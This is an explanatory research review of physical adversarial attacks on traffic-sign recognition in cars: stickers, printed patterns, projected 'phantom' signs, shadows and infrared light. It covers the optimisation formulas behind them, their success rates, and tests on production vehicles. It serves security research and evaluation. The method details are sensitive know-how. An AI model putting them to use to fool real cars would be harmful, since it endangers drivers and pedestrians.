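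Digital attacks are still useful for measuring the worst-case error rate. A successful attack proves that at least one permitted change makes the network misread that picture, so the share of pictures misread after an attack is a minimum for the worst-case error rate. A stronger attack may raise that minimum. The drop from 97 to 55 per cent between Gao and colleagues' two methods shows that a failed attack proves very little. Researchers can also run the same attack on all 12,630 test images and on many networks, without printing anything or waiting for suitable weather.

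A worst-case error rate of 90 per cent applies to images altered by an attacker. It does not predict how often a car will misread signs on the road, since nobody has tampered with most of them. A physical attack could also cause a higher error rate, because a sticker changes a small part of the picture by far more than 4/255 and so falls outside the set of changes that most gradient attacks search.

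## Changes made to the sign or the light on it

An attacker who alters a road sign chooses the colours of the print, but the printer, the weather, the lens and the position of the car also affect the pixel values that reach the network. In 2017 two groups of American researchers tested how well attacks work despite these effects. They reached opposite conclusions, partly because they attacked different kinds of program.

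### Printed stop signs that mostly failed

Lu and colleagues began with 180 photographs of American stop signs, taken from a car at various distances and angles. For 100 of them, they computed changes meant to make YOLO, a popular detector, miss the sign. They used three digital methods, including the one-step gradient attack and its many-step version. The changes were large, with the one-step attack shifting every pixel value by 51 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

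The researchers printed altered and unaltered versions of the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed them from half a metre and from a metre and a half. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, this is like seeing a real sign from a few metres away. At half a metre, YOLO detected 65 per cent of the unaltered prints but only 29 per cent of those altered by the many-step attack. At a metre and a half, where the fine details of the alteration had blurred, the rates were almost the same, at 28 and 27 per cent.

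The result at the longer distance is weak evidence, though, because YOLO missed most of the unaltered prints there too, leaving few detections for an attack to prevent. Lu and colleagues also calculated a destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that stop working after printing and photographing. For the many-step attack, it rose from 32 to 86 per cent between the two distances. Their formula counts only pictures in which YOLO had found the unaltered sign, at most about 30 of the hundred.

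The team also altered 30 signs to fool a classifier, then tested the prints on the YOLO detector. The one-step version lowered YOLO's detection rate from 67 to 47 per cent at half a metre, and from 30 to 7 per cent at a metre and a half. It still worked at the longer distance because its patterns were coarser and showed up better from farther away.

For a road test, the researchers fixed sign-sized posters to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely missed the altered signs. In one case it classified the sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in all the others. They argued that a car could therefore take a rolling majority vote over the frames and still stop.

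None of their three methods accounted for distance or angle when computing the change. They acknowledged that the attack on YOLO was also inefficient, because it tried to suppress all of the detector's output, most of which has nothing to do with stop signs. The trials show that changes computed for a single image mostly fail on the road, but provide little evidence about changes computed to work throughout a car's approach to the sign.

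### An attack computed over many views

Eykholt and colleagues built the approach into the calculation. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, starts from the single-picture problem given near the start of this report and becomes:

$$\underset{\delta}{\mathrm{argmin}}\;\; \lambda \lVert M_x\cdot\delta \rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

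As before, $\delta$ is the change, $f_\theta$ is the network and $y^*$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. The mask $M_x$ is a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the picture. Multiplying the change by the mask removes the change wherever the mask is zero. The attacker uses the mask to keep the change on the sign, since they cannot alter the background, and can also use it to give the change the outline of ordinary graffiti. The first term measures the size of the masked change, weighted by $\lambda$.

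The second term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce:

$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P} \lvert \hat p - p' \rvert$$

$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the change and $P$ is the set of printable colours. For each colour in the change, the formula multiplies together that colour's distances from all the printable ones. If the colour is printable, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero. A colour far from every printable colour adds a large penalty.

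The third term addresses Lu and colleagues' point about distance by averaging the loss over many views $x_i$ of the sign. The views come from photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light, with random crops and brightness changes added by computer. The function $T_i$ rotates and scales the change to match the sign in each view.

Averaging the loss over views favours a pattern that works moderately well in all of them over one that works very well in some and fails in others. Suppose there are three views, and the loss in each is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the wrong label. A pattern that produces probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 has losses of 0.01, 0.01 and 4.61, which average 1.54. A pattern that produces 0.6 in every view has an average loss of 0.51, so the program selects it.

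### What the stickers did to two classifiers

Eykholt and colleagues tested two networks of their own. LISA-CNN recognised 17 common American signs with 91 per cent accuracy. GTSRB-CNN used the German benchmark, but with American stop signs because the researchers did not have German ones. In the stationary tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, up to about 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted an attack as a success only if the network gave the altered sign the chosen wrong label and read an unaltered sign correctly from the same position.

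LISA-CNN classified a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it as "speed limit 45" from all 15 positions. The researchers also filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 32 km/h, starting about 76 metres away and ending when the car passed the sign, and classified every tenth frame. The stickers worked in 84.8 per cent of those frames, which would fit 28 out of 33. Stickers designed to look more like ordinary graffiti worked from only 10 of the 15 positions, and all five failures were within about three metres of the sign.

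Another set of stickers made GTSRB-CNN classify a stop sign as "speed limit 80" from 12 of the 15 positions (80 per cent) and in 87.5 per cent of the drive-by frames. The network still classified the sign correctly from two of the other three positions.

The two networks differed greatly in confidence. GTSRB-CNN gave the false 80 limit a probability of at least 0.95 from straight ahead at 3 to 12 metres. A car that ignored low-confidence readings would have accepted all of these. LISA-CNN gave its false 45 limit a probability between 0.37 and 0.79. It misread an altered right-turn sign from every position, but never with a probability above 0.52. A strict threshold could have rejected all of LISA-CNN's errors, though perhaps many correct readings too.

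GTSRB-CNN, a public version of Sermanet and LeCun's multi-scale design, read 95.7 per cent of its test images correctly, a lower score than the average person's in the German contest. The network that the stickers fooled was therefore neither the winning committee nor one that reads signs as well as people. But it correctly read 99.4 per cent of the team's own 181 photographs of stop signs, so weakness on ordinary stop signs cannot explain why it failed on the altered one.

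A bigger limitation is that the researchers cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it as it did in the pictures used to compute the stickers. They later repeated the test with random crops that contained at least most of the sign. LISA-CNN then gave the chosen label to 70 per cent of the pictures and some wrong label to 90 per cent. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60 and 100 per cent. The stickers therefore still caused errors without careful cropping, but were less likely to produce the error the attacker had chosen.

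### Whether a cropped sign stands in for a detector

A car has to find a sign before it can classify it. In the autumn of 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos by Eykholt and colleagues. YOLO divides the picture into a grid and predicts boxes and labels for every cell at once. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region. Both detected the altered signs about as well as the real ones. The paper gives no detection rates because the researchers thought the effect too strong to need statistics.

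They gave several reasons why detectors might be harder to fool than a classifier that receives a neat crop:

- Cropping a sign closely and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the classifier gets nearly the same picture every time.
- The classifiers worked on pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker has fewer pixels to change. YOLO's predictions each draw on an area of at least 64 by 64.
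- A detector's boxes are never quite accurate, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place within the box from frame to frame.
- A detector can also use the surroundings of the sign, which the crop removes.

Lu and colleagues also had a more theoretical objection. A network that is accurate on ordinary pictures makes errors in only a small part of the space of possible pictures. If one pattern fools the network over a range of distances and two viewing angles, the errors must form a continuous three-dimensional sheet in that space, and the sheet must follow the changes that a moving camera causes. They saw no reason why the errors would be so well organised, and found it simpler to suppose that close cropping had removed those changes.

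The objection does not fully account for RP2, which searches specifically for a pattern that stays effective across views. With such a search, the network's errors need not be organised. The random-crop results also suggest that cropping was only part of the explanation.

Lu and colleagues' experiment was also an easier test for YOLO than an attack designed against it would have been. Eykholt and colleagues had computed the stickers on two small sign classifiers, while YOLO and Faster R-CNN were larger networks trained on everyday photographs. The stickers' failure shows that they did not transfer to these detectors, but a pattern computed on a detector might still fool it. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

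### The sceptics fool a detector

By the end of the year, three of the four sceptics had produced a working attack themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed 22 approaches to stop signs. They made three patterns, each designed to lower Faster R-CNN's score for "stop sign" across frames from 12 of the videos, and kept five of the other videos for testing. When they added the patterns to the video files, Faster R-CNN found the sign in only 12 of 260 altered frames.

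The patterns worked less well when printed. The team stuck each one to a real sign, drove past and filmed it next to an unaltered sign. The two milder designs made little difference. Faster R-CNN detected them in 65 and 43 per cent of frames, and the unaltered signs beside them in 58 and 48 per cent. It detected the third and most extreme design in 37 per cent of frames, and the unaltered sign in 74 per cent.

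Even that effect depended on the background. Against trees, Faster R-CNN found the extreme design in 13 of 77 frames and the unaltered sign in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it found the extreme design in 65 of 132 frames and the unaltered sign in 80 of 128. The unaltered sign was 20 inches across instead of 30, which made it harder to detect and so probably hid part of the pattern's effect.

Lu and colleagues could fool the detector on a single picture with a tiny change, but to fool it across views they had to alter the sign drastically. Changes confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed. The researchers suspected that tiny changes work because their numerical effects add up, as in the worked example of the weighted sum, and that this stops working as soon as the view shifts. Larger changes may resemble something the network has learned to recognise, and that resemblance would survive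 a change of view.

### Detectors that missed the sign on the whole approach

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) criticised that experiment because the sign was hard even for people to see against the trees. They attacked Faster R-CNN with Expectation over Transformation, which, like RP2's third term, averages the loss over random changes of position, size and angle. Their program also averaged the loss over all the regions the detector proposed around the sign, because one correctly labelled region would reveal the sign. They limited where the colours could change so that the word on the sign stayed easy to read.

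For the drive-by tests, the researchers fixed each altered sign beside a real one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 60 metres away at 8 to 24 km/h. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It labelled the altered sign as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames in one test, and in none of the 445 and 367 frames in the other two. Two of the tests were meant to make it detect a person or a sports ball instead. It did so in 47 and 36 per cent of frames, and in nearly all the others it detected nothing.

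This is the strongest evidence in the dispute that an altered sign can fool a network from far away to close up. The real sign beside it rules out bad light or a weak detector as the cause, and a majority vote over the frames would not have helped. It answers the question Lu and colleagues asked in their first paper, at least for one detector at low speed.

The changes were very visible, and Chen and colleagues accept that people would probably notice something odd about the signs but still read them correctly. The team also tested fainter versions indoors from 15 positions. The faint version of the "person" sign made the detector fail from 13 per cent of positions, compared with 93 per cent for the strong one. For the other two designs, the failure rate fell from 93 to 53 per cent and from 73 to 53 per cent.

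Chen and colleagues also computed their patterns with full knowledge of the detector. When they ran the 15 indoor photographs of each strong design through seven other detectors, those detectors still found a stop sign in 57 per cent of cases for "person", 71 per cent for "sports ball" and 97 per cent for the third design. One detector closely related to the target missed nearly all the "person" and "sports ball" signs, while some others missed none, so an attacker who didn't know which detector a car used could not have counted on these designs working.

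The group behind RP2 also moved on to detectors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* replaces the classifier's loss with the highest probability that YOLO gives to a stop sign anywhere in the picture:

$$J_d(x,y) = \max_{s,\,b}\; P\big(s, b, y, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $s$ is one of the 361 cells of YOLO's grid, $b$ is one of the five boxes predicted for each cell, and $y$ is the label "stop sign". The sign disappears from the output only when all 1,805 boxes score below the detection threshold, so the program keeps lowering the highest score. It also places the sign at random positions and angles in the picture, because early patterns stopped working as soon as the sign moved. A smoothness term replaces the old measure of size, because very pixelated patterns stopped working at a distance.

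The table shows the share of video frames in which each detector missed the altered stop sign. The patterns were computed on YOLO, so the figures for Faster R-CNN measure how well the patterns transfer to another detector.

| Detector and change | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO, poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO, stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, poster over the whole sign | 85.9% | 40.2% |
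| Faster R-CNN, stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

A majority vote would widen the gap between these rates. If frames were independent and the car had to find the sign in at least three of the last five frames, the outdoor stickers would hide the sign from YOLO about 74 per cent of the time and from Faster R-CNN only 5 per cent of the time. Consecutive frames are similar, so the vote would change the rates less.

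The recordings began only nine metres from the sign. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in two thirds of a second, and it needs to have read the sign by the time it is that close. The paper also reports that poor light, long distances and sharp angles hid the details of the pattern and made the attack fail. YOLO often found the sign again once the stickers began to leave the picture. These results are therefore much weaker evidence about a car's whole approach to a sign than those from the car park. The paper also gives no rate for an unaltered sign for comparison.

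### Patterns that networks take for signs

All of these attacks need a real sign to alter, but an appearing attack needs only a surface that the camera will see. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* includes an early version. In videos of stickers on a wall and a cupboard, filmed from within three metres, YOLO detected nonexistent stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video. The results varied with sticker size, surroundings and camera movement.

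*DARTS* and *Rogue Signs* had by then explored a similar idea with classifiers, starting from logos and adverts instead of stop signs. Later work on appearing attacks, including *Seeing isn't Believing* and a 2022 paper by Jia and colleagues, targeted detectors. In these attacks a program adjusts the pattern pixel by pixel until the detector reports the chosen sign. Ma and colleagues argue that the patterns look like coloured noise, which people may find suspicious on a billboard, and that they tend to fit the network on which the attacker computed them, so they transfer badly to others.

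Ma and colleagues' own attack, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Such a model learns to remove noise from pictures step by step. To create a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, with the description guiding each step. Because the model learned from ordinary pictures, its output looks more like a logo or street art than like noise.

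An earlier attack called NDD had used a text-to-image model in this way, but without aiming the result at a detector. Ma and colleagues found that it had three problems:

- It spread the pattern over the whole scene, including background that an attacker could not control.
- It worked mainly for signs that the image model knew well. In one of their tests, the success rate was 82.2 per cent for stop signs but 14.6 per cent for Chinese speed limits.
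- Its pictures often contained a readable "STOP" or digit. In a survey, 68 per cent of participants took them for real traffic signs.

A picture with the last problem is by definition not adversarial, because if people also read it as a stop sign, it is simply a fake sign. DiffSign concentrates the calculation on the object and discourages recognisable letters and digits, with help from CLIP, the network trained to match pictures with captions. DiffSign can also imitate a reference picture, which helps with signs that were rare in the image model's training data.

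Ma and colleagues report an average success rate of 83.3 per cent for printed patterns across different distances, angles, lighting and sign types. They say this is about 3.6 times the rate of NDD and 4.9 times that of the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*. If those ratios refer to the average, the older attacks worked in roughly 23 and 17 per cent of cases. Elsewhere they give NDD a rate of 15.3 per cent, so the size of the advantage depends on the test. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, and an attack often does worse in another team's comparison than in its own paper.

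Ma and colleagues report, for seven sign detectors, that DiffSign's patterns work on networks they were not computed on. This may be because the patterns contain features that many networks associate with a sign, whereas a pattern built pixel by pixel can exploit quirks of one network.

### Patches that leave the symbols uncovered

Ji and colleagues kept their patches to the rim of the sign, away from the digits and arrows. Their program makes the network misread the sign and also matches the patch to the sign's colours and texture. It measures colour difference on a scale designed to follow human vision, and starts matching the texture only once the colours are close, because people hardly notice texture when the colours clash.

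They tested four classifiers of Chinese signs, which were between 96.8 and 99.4 per cent accurate on unaltered pictures. When they altered the picture files directly, the attack succeeded between 80.1 and 92.0 per cent of the time. To test it physically, they printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight from half a metre to a metre and a half away, much as Lu and colleagues had done eight years earlier. This time, all four classifiers read the unaltered prints correctly, so the patch caused every error.

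The network on which the team had computed the patches misread 78.3 per cent of the photographs. The other three misread 43.3, 46.7 and 51.7 per cent. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 60, which suggests a small test, and the researchers had chosen the patches that transferred best between networks in digital images. The patches became less effective as the camera moved away, even over that single metre. The researchers attribute part of this drop to the small size of the prints, which is plausible, but a sign also appears small in a car camera's picture when it first comes into view.

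Ji and colleagues' patch attack worked on more pictures than an older one, but it scored slightly lower on similarity to the original sign (0.929 against 0.959, where 1 is the maximum). They left testing with human observers to future work. Their patches are less conspicuous than Chen and colleagues' signs, but they have not yet fooled a detector or worked from a moving car.

### Shadows, projectors and invisible light

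An attacker can use light to change how a sign looks without attaching anything to it. The light leaves no trace, and the attacker can switch it off or work from a distance. Ji and colleagues list shadows, projected patterns, laser beams, neon light and reflected light among the methods that other researchers have tried. They point out that most of these methods need special equipment and suitable ambient light, and that a system can check for the unusual optical features they produce.

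A shadow can only darken part of a sign. The attacker can choose its shape and position but can't control individual pixels, so there are far fewer possibilities to search. That is probably why the shadow attack in Ji and colleagues' comparison needs only the network's output, not its weights. On the picture files, it fooled one of their classifiers about as often as their own patches did. It changed the pixels about three times as much on average (19.1 compared with 6.3), but a driver might well find a shadow more natural than a strange rim, so pixel difference is a poor guide to what people would find suspicious.

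Shadows on real signs are less predictable than those in a picture file. They need direct light from one side, and a shadow cast by the sun moves during the day. Digital tests by MohajerAnsari and colleagues also showed that shadow attacks transfer only partly.

A projector has the opposite limitation, since it can add light but not take it away. A surface that reflects a share $\rho$ of the light falling on it has a brightness of roughly

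$$\rho\,(A + P)$$

where $A$ is the ambient light and $P$ is the light from the projector. The relative change is therefore $P/A$. If a projector doubles the brightness of part of a sign at dusk, then in daylight a thousand times stronger the same projector changes it by only 0.1 per cent. That is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary picture file. An attack like the one in *SLAP*, which hides a stop sign with a projector, is for this reason mainly a threat in weak light. A success rate measured in a dim room says little about a sunny road.

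People can see a projected pattern, and they might find it stranger than graffiti. Two other approaches use differences between cameras and eyes. Many cameras record a picture row by row, so light that flickers too fast for people to notice can leave bright and dark stripes across the picture. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes*, mentioned earlier, uses this effect. Some camera sensors also respond to infrared light, so an infrared laser reflected off a sign could show up in the picture while drivers see nothing unusual. A good infrared filter in front of the sensor would remove most of the infrared light.

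These approaches do more than any sticker to meet the requirement that people still read the sign correctly, because the sign looks unchanged to a person. But they depend on how a particular camera works as well as on the network behind it, whereas an attacker using a sticker has to guess only the network.

### How the success rates compare

The tests used different measures of success, so their percentages can't be used to rank the attacks. The table gives the main results for printed changes, with the conditions that affect them most. In every row except the last, the researchers computed the change on the same network they tested it on. The last row, Ma and colleagues' average, also includes patterns transferred from one network to another.

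| Source | Program tested | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Classifier of American signs | Moving car, signs cropped by hand | 84.8% of frames given the chosen speed limit |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Classifier trained on German signs | Moving car, signs cropped by hand | 87.5% of frames given the chosen speed limit |
| Lu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Moving car, most extreme design | Sign missed in 63% of frames, compared with 26% when unaltered |
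| Chen and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Moving car in a car park | Sign missed or misread in 1,216 of 1,217 frames |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* | YOLO | Outdoors, from nine metres, stickers | Sign missed in 63.5% of frames |
| Ji and colleagues | Classifier of Chinese signs | Small prints, up to 1.5 metres | 78.3% of photographs misread |
| Ma and colleagues | Sign detectors | Various distances, angles and light | False sign reported in 83.3% of cases on average |

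A test is most convincing when it uses a moving car and a detector that has to find the sign in the scene. Only the experiments of Lu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues had both features, and they needed conspicuous changes to the whole sign. The less noticeable stickers and patches worked on hand-cropped pictures or at short range. In tests outdoors or on paper, every altered sign lost much of its effect on a network other than the one it was designed to fool. An attacker who wants to fool a car on sale has to rely on this kind of transfer.

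## Whether the attacks work on cars on sale

Attackers and researchers can't see the weights of the network in a car on sale or what the network detects in each frame, so researchers usually judge an attack by what appears on the dashboard. The early tests covered one or two systems each. Wang and colleagues later ran the same attacks on four cars from different makers.

### Early tests on one or two systems

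In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive security unit of the electronics company Harman report what they believed was the first successful physical attack on a production car's sign reader. They adapted the method from *DARTS* to speed-limit signs and restricted the changes to shades of grey, so that they looked more like wear or sun damage than sabotage.

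The team expected fewer than 5 per cent of their signs to work on an unknown car, so they tested them before printing any. They showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles. They ran the photographs through a different classifier from the one they had used to compute the signs. About 100 signs fooled this second classifier from more than 90 per cent of the positions where it classified the original correctly, and the team printed some of these at full size.

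The researchers drove a car past the printed signs on a test track in the Negev desert, at 30 to 70 km/h, and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal network. About 40 per cent of the signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The researchers counted a sign as successful if the car reported the false limit they had chosen, or if the sign reader froze for about a minute, which happened with some signs for reasons they could not determine. They counted a sign that the car ignored as a failure, although in a study of hiding attacks it would have been a success.

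The 40 per cent figure is for the best of 1,500 candidates, so it is a poor guide to how often an unscreened sign would work. Morgulis and colleagues do not name the car or its sign-reading hardware, so other researchers can't repeat the test on the same model. They also report no answer from the maker.

In 2020 the security company McAfee published a test of a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, both with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye that used its EyeQ3 chip. The researchers had first computed sticker patterns that made a classifier in their laboratory misread a 35 mph sign. Similar stickers made the Tesla's display show 85 mph. The team then gradually reduced the stickers to one strip of black tape, about five centimetres long, that lengthened the middle bar of the 3. The car still read the sign as 85 mph.

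The strip of tape did not come from a calculation, so it is not strictly an adversarial perturbation. It also made the 3 look a little more like an 8 by lengthening the middle bar. In the laboratory examples that McAfee published, the classifier had read the altered sign as 45, not 85. The stickers may therefore have worked on the Tesla because they too made the 3 look more like an 8, and not because a calculated pattern transferred. According to The Drive, the researchers looked for changes that would still let people easily read the sign as 35. McAfee says that many people who saw the tape did not notice the alteration, but it reports no test with drivers.

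McAfee told both companies about the results in the autumn of 2019. Both thanked the researchers but announced no plans to fix the existing system, and Mobileye said that its newer cameras dealt with the problem. The researchers could not fool a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, though they describe that test as very limited. Fortune (2020) printed a company reply that autonomous vehicles would use other data, such as crowd-sourced maps, as well as sensing. That safeguard is for future vehicles, and it is unclear from the reply whether the 2016 cars had one.

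A third group, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, used ordinary pictures of signs instead of altered ones. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues fitted a Renault Captur with the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera with a small display that warns the driver but doesn't control the car. They drove at about 25 km/h towards a white screen on which they projected speed limit signs. A sign that appeared for a tenth of a second was enough to fool the camera. The attack worked at every hour they tried, but best in the evening and at night.

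The system accepted signs in the wrong colours but rejected all seven wrong shapes. It ignored most impossible limits, but read a projected 69 as 60, 88 as 80 and 190 as 110. The team then used a projector on a drone to make the system report a limit of 90 km/h in a street where the limit was 30 km/h.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues at the same university call such projected or displayed images phantoms in *Phantom of the ADAS*. They also tested a Tesla Model X with versions 2.5 and 3 of Tesla's own hardware. A stop sign that appeared for 125 milliseconds in an advert on a digital billboard made Autopilot stop the car in the road.

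Neither company accepted that it had a fault to fix. According to the researchers, as reported in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, Mobileye replied that its system had seen an image of a street sign and that "this is good enough". Tesla declined to comment on a car whose settings the researchers had changed. They had used an experimental stop-sign function in an early demonstration, so they left that demonstration out of their paper at the time.

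In a call described in Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, Mobileye's executives argued that the drone attack was not spoofing, a word they reserved for inputs that a person would not recognise as an attack. That distinction is reasonable, since the projected speed limit was simply a fake sign. But a driver would probably not obey a stop sign that flashed up in an advert for an eighth of a second. The phantoms show that these systems accepted a sign by its appearance, largely regardless of where it was or how long it lasted.

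### Three published attacks on four recent cars

In the early tests, each team tried an attack it had developed itself on a single system with older hardware. Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks published by other researchers would work on cars then on sale. They borrowed or rented four cars from the model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the makers, they listed five models, one of which they had not tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

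Of the four cars, labelled C1 to C4, C1 recognised only stop signs, C2 recognised stop signs and speed limits, and C3 and C4 recognised only speed limits. The team tested stop signs and 25 mph limits, which are common near homes and schools in the United States.

Wang's team chose the three hiding attacks that other researchers had shown to transfer between networks in the physical world: the detector version of RP2, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and the 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues. None of the three groups had released its code, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. On the detectors attacked in those papers, the rebuilt RP2 and Jia attacks worked about as often as the originals. The rebuilt *Seeing isn't Believing* attack worked more often, at 84.5 per cent compared with 60.5 per cent for the original. Poor reconstruction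 is therefore unlikely to explain failures on the cars.

The researchers computed each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two substitutes and five sign functions gave 30 combinations, and they tested each one in three drives. They worked on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and measured the light to keep conditions similar. Each drive began about 50 metres from the sign, farther away than the car could detect an unaltered one, and the car approached at 5 mph (8 km/h), the speed limit on the roof.

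An attack counted as a success if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. The speed limit test used the later point because all three cars that recognised speed limits displayed the new limit only when they were about halfway past the sign. Without an attack, the cars showed the correct sign in every run.

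| Attack | Average transfer rate in the original paper | Computed on YOLO v5 | Computed on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | No effect on any car | Hid the stop sign from C2 in 3 of 3 runs |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | Hid the stop sign from C2 in 3 of 3 runs | No effect on any car |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | No effect on any car | No effect on any car |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67 per cent), compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Both hid the stop sign from C2, but no attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. A published transfer rate is evidently a poor guide to how an attack will perform on a particular car. The attack with the best published record, which had fooled an unnamed production car in its own paper, failed on all four cars, while RP2, which had the worst record, succeeded in every run in one combination.

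The gap between 6.67 and 51.6 per cent is partly due to different measures. The original papers mostly reported model-level success, while Wang and colleagues measured system-level success.

Three runs are also very few. An attack that worked half the time would fail all three runs in one test out of eight. Wang and colleagues reply that no combination gave mixed results, and that the car had many chances to detect the sign in every run. The three runs with all 14 signs (two unaltered and 12 altered) took over two hours per car. Thirty runs would have taken more than ten hours, and the light would have changed too much for a fair comparison. Their argument is reasonable for the overall pattern, since about half of the combinations should have worked if the published average applied to cars, but it is weaker for any single combination.

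The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because they counted all sales by the five listed brands, including the one they did not test, and assumed that one model represents everything a brand sells. If the untested model was the Toyota, the other four brands account for only about 19 per cent by the same method.

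### How the researchers found the memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars might be storing a sign once they had detected it. Ordinary tracking software also keeps an object in memory when it briefly disappears, but typically for no more than about three seconds. To find out whether the cars remembered signs for longer, the team ran a separate test with unaltered signs:

1. Park the car and show it a sign at the roadside ahead for one or three seconds.
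2. Hide the sign and wait for 20, 40 or 60 seconds.
3. Drive past the place where the sign had been and watch the display.

C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit as they passed the empty spot, even after a minute. C2 did the same, and also kept showing a stop sign until it had passed the place where the sign had stood. All three cars behaved this way in every run, even when the sign had been in view for only one second, but C1 never did.

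This is the evidence for spatial memorisation, since the car must store the sign's position, or the distance left to it, as well as its type. Storing the location is useful because a passing lorry can hide a stop sign from the camera just before the junction, and a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards. The designers may therefore have added this feature without considering attacks.

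### From success in each frame to success over the approach

With such a memory, the average share of frames in which an attack works can be very misleading. In their presentation slides, Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that never works on one stretch of road and always works on another, so its average success is 50 per cent. Because the car remembers a sign after detecting it once, a hiding attack with this pattern always fails and an appearing attack always succeeds.

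The general version starts from the time $t$ for which a car must see a sign in order to store it. At speed $v$, the car covers a distance $vt$ in that time. If it can detect the sign from a distance $d$, the approach contains

$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

segments, and the car has one chance to store the sign in each. Let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate in segment $j$. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment. If the segments are independent, its overall success rate is the product of the separate rates:

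$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j$$

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. The chance of failure in segment $j$ is $1-f_j$, so the attack's overall success rate is

$$\text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1-f_j)$$

Suppose an attack works 80 per cent of the time in each of five segments. A hiding attack succeeds on $0.8^5$, or 33 per cent, of approaches. An appearing attack succeeds on $1-0.2^5$, or 99.97 per cent. The average over frames would be 80 per cent for both.

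Hiding has to work in every segment and appearing in only one, so hiding is never easier if the success rates in each segment are equal. The gap depends on the rates. With five segments and 50 per cent success in each, hiding succeeds on about 3 per cent of approaches and appearing on about 97 per cent.

Researchers rarely measure success in segments of exactly the length $vt$. If they have measured it in $n$ equal stretches of road instead, each stretch contains $m/n$ segments, and Wang and colleagues raise each measured rate to that power:

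$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{d/(nvt)}$$

### The old attacks with the new measure

The researchers then printed the three hiding attacks on stop signs and tested them outdoors on the detectors they were designed for. They measured the success rate in each five-metre stretch of the last 30 metres. For the system-level rate, they averaged the formula's results over three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph) and over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second.

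| Distance to the sign | RP2 | *Seeing isn't Believing* | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average over frames | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| System-level rate | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hides the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only a tenth of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and that weak stretch alone makes its score very low. Jia and colleagues' attack is weakest in the middle of the approach. The *Seeing isn't Believing* attack hides the sign in at least 56 per cent of frames at every distance, and its score is about half its average success rate.

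These scores depend heavily on $t$, which nobody knows for any of the cars. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 about 15 per cent if a car needs one second to store a sign, but only about 2 per cent if it needs half a second. One second was the shortest time for which the team showed the cars a sign. The Mobileye 630 recognised a projected sign after a tenth of a second, so $t$ could be much lower for some systems.

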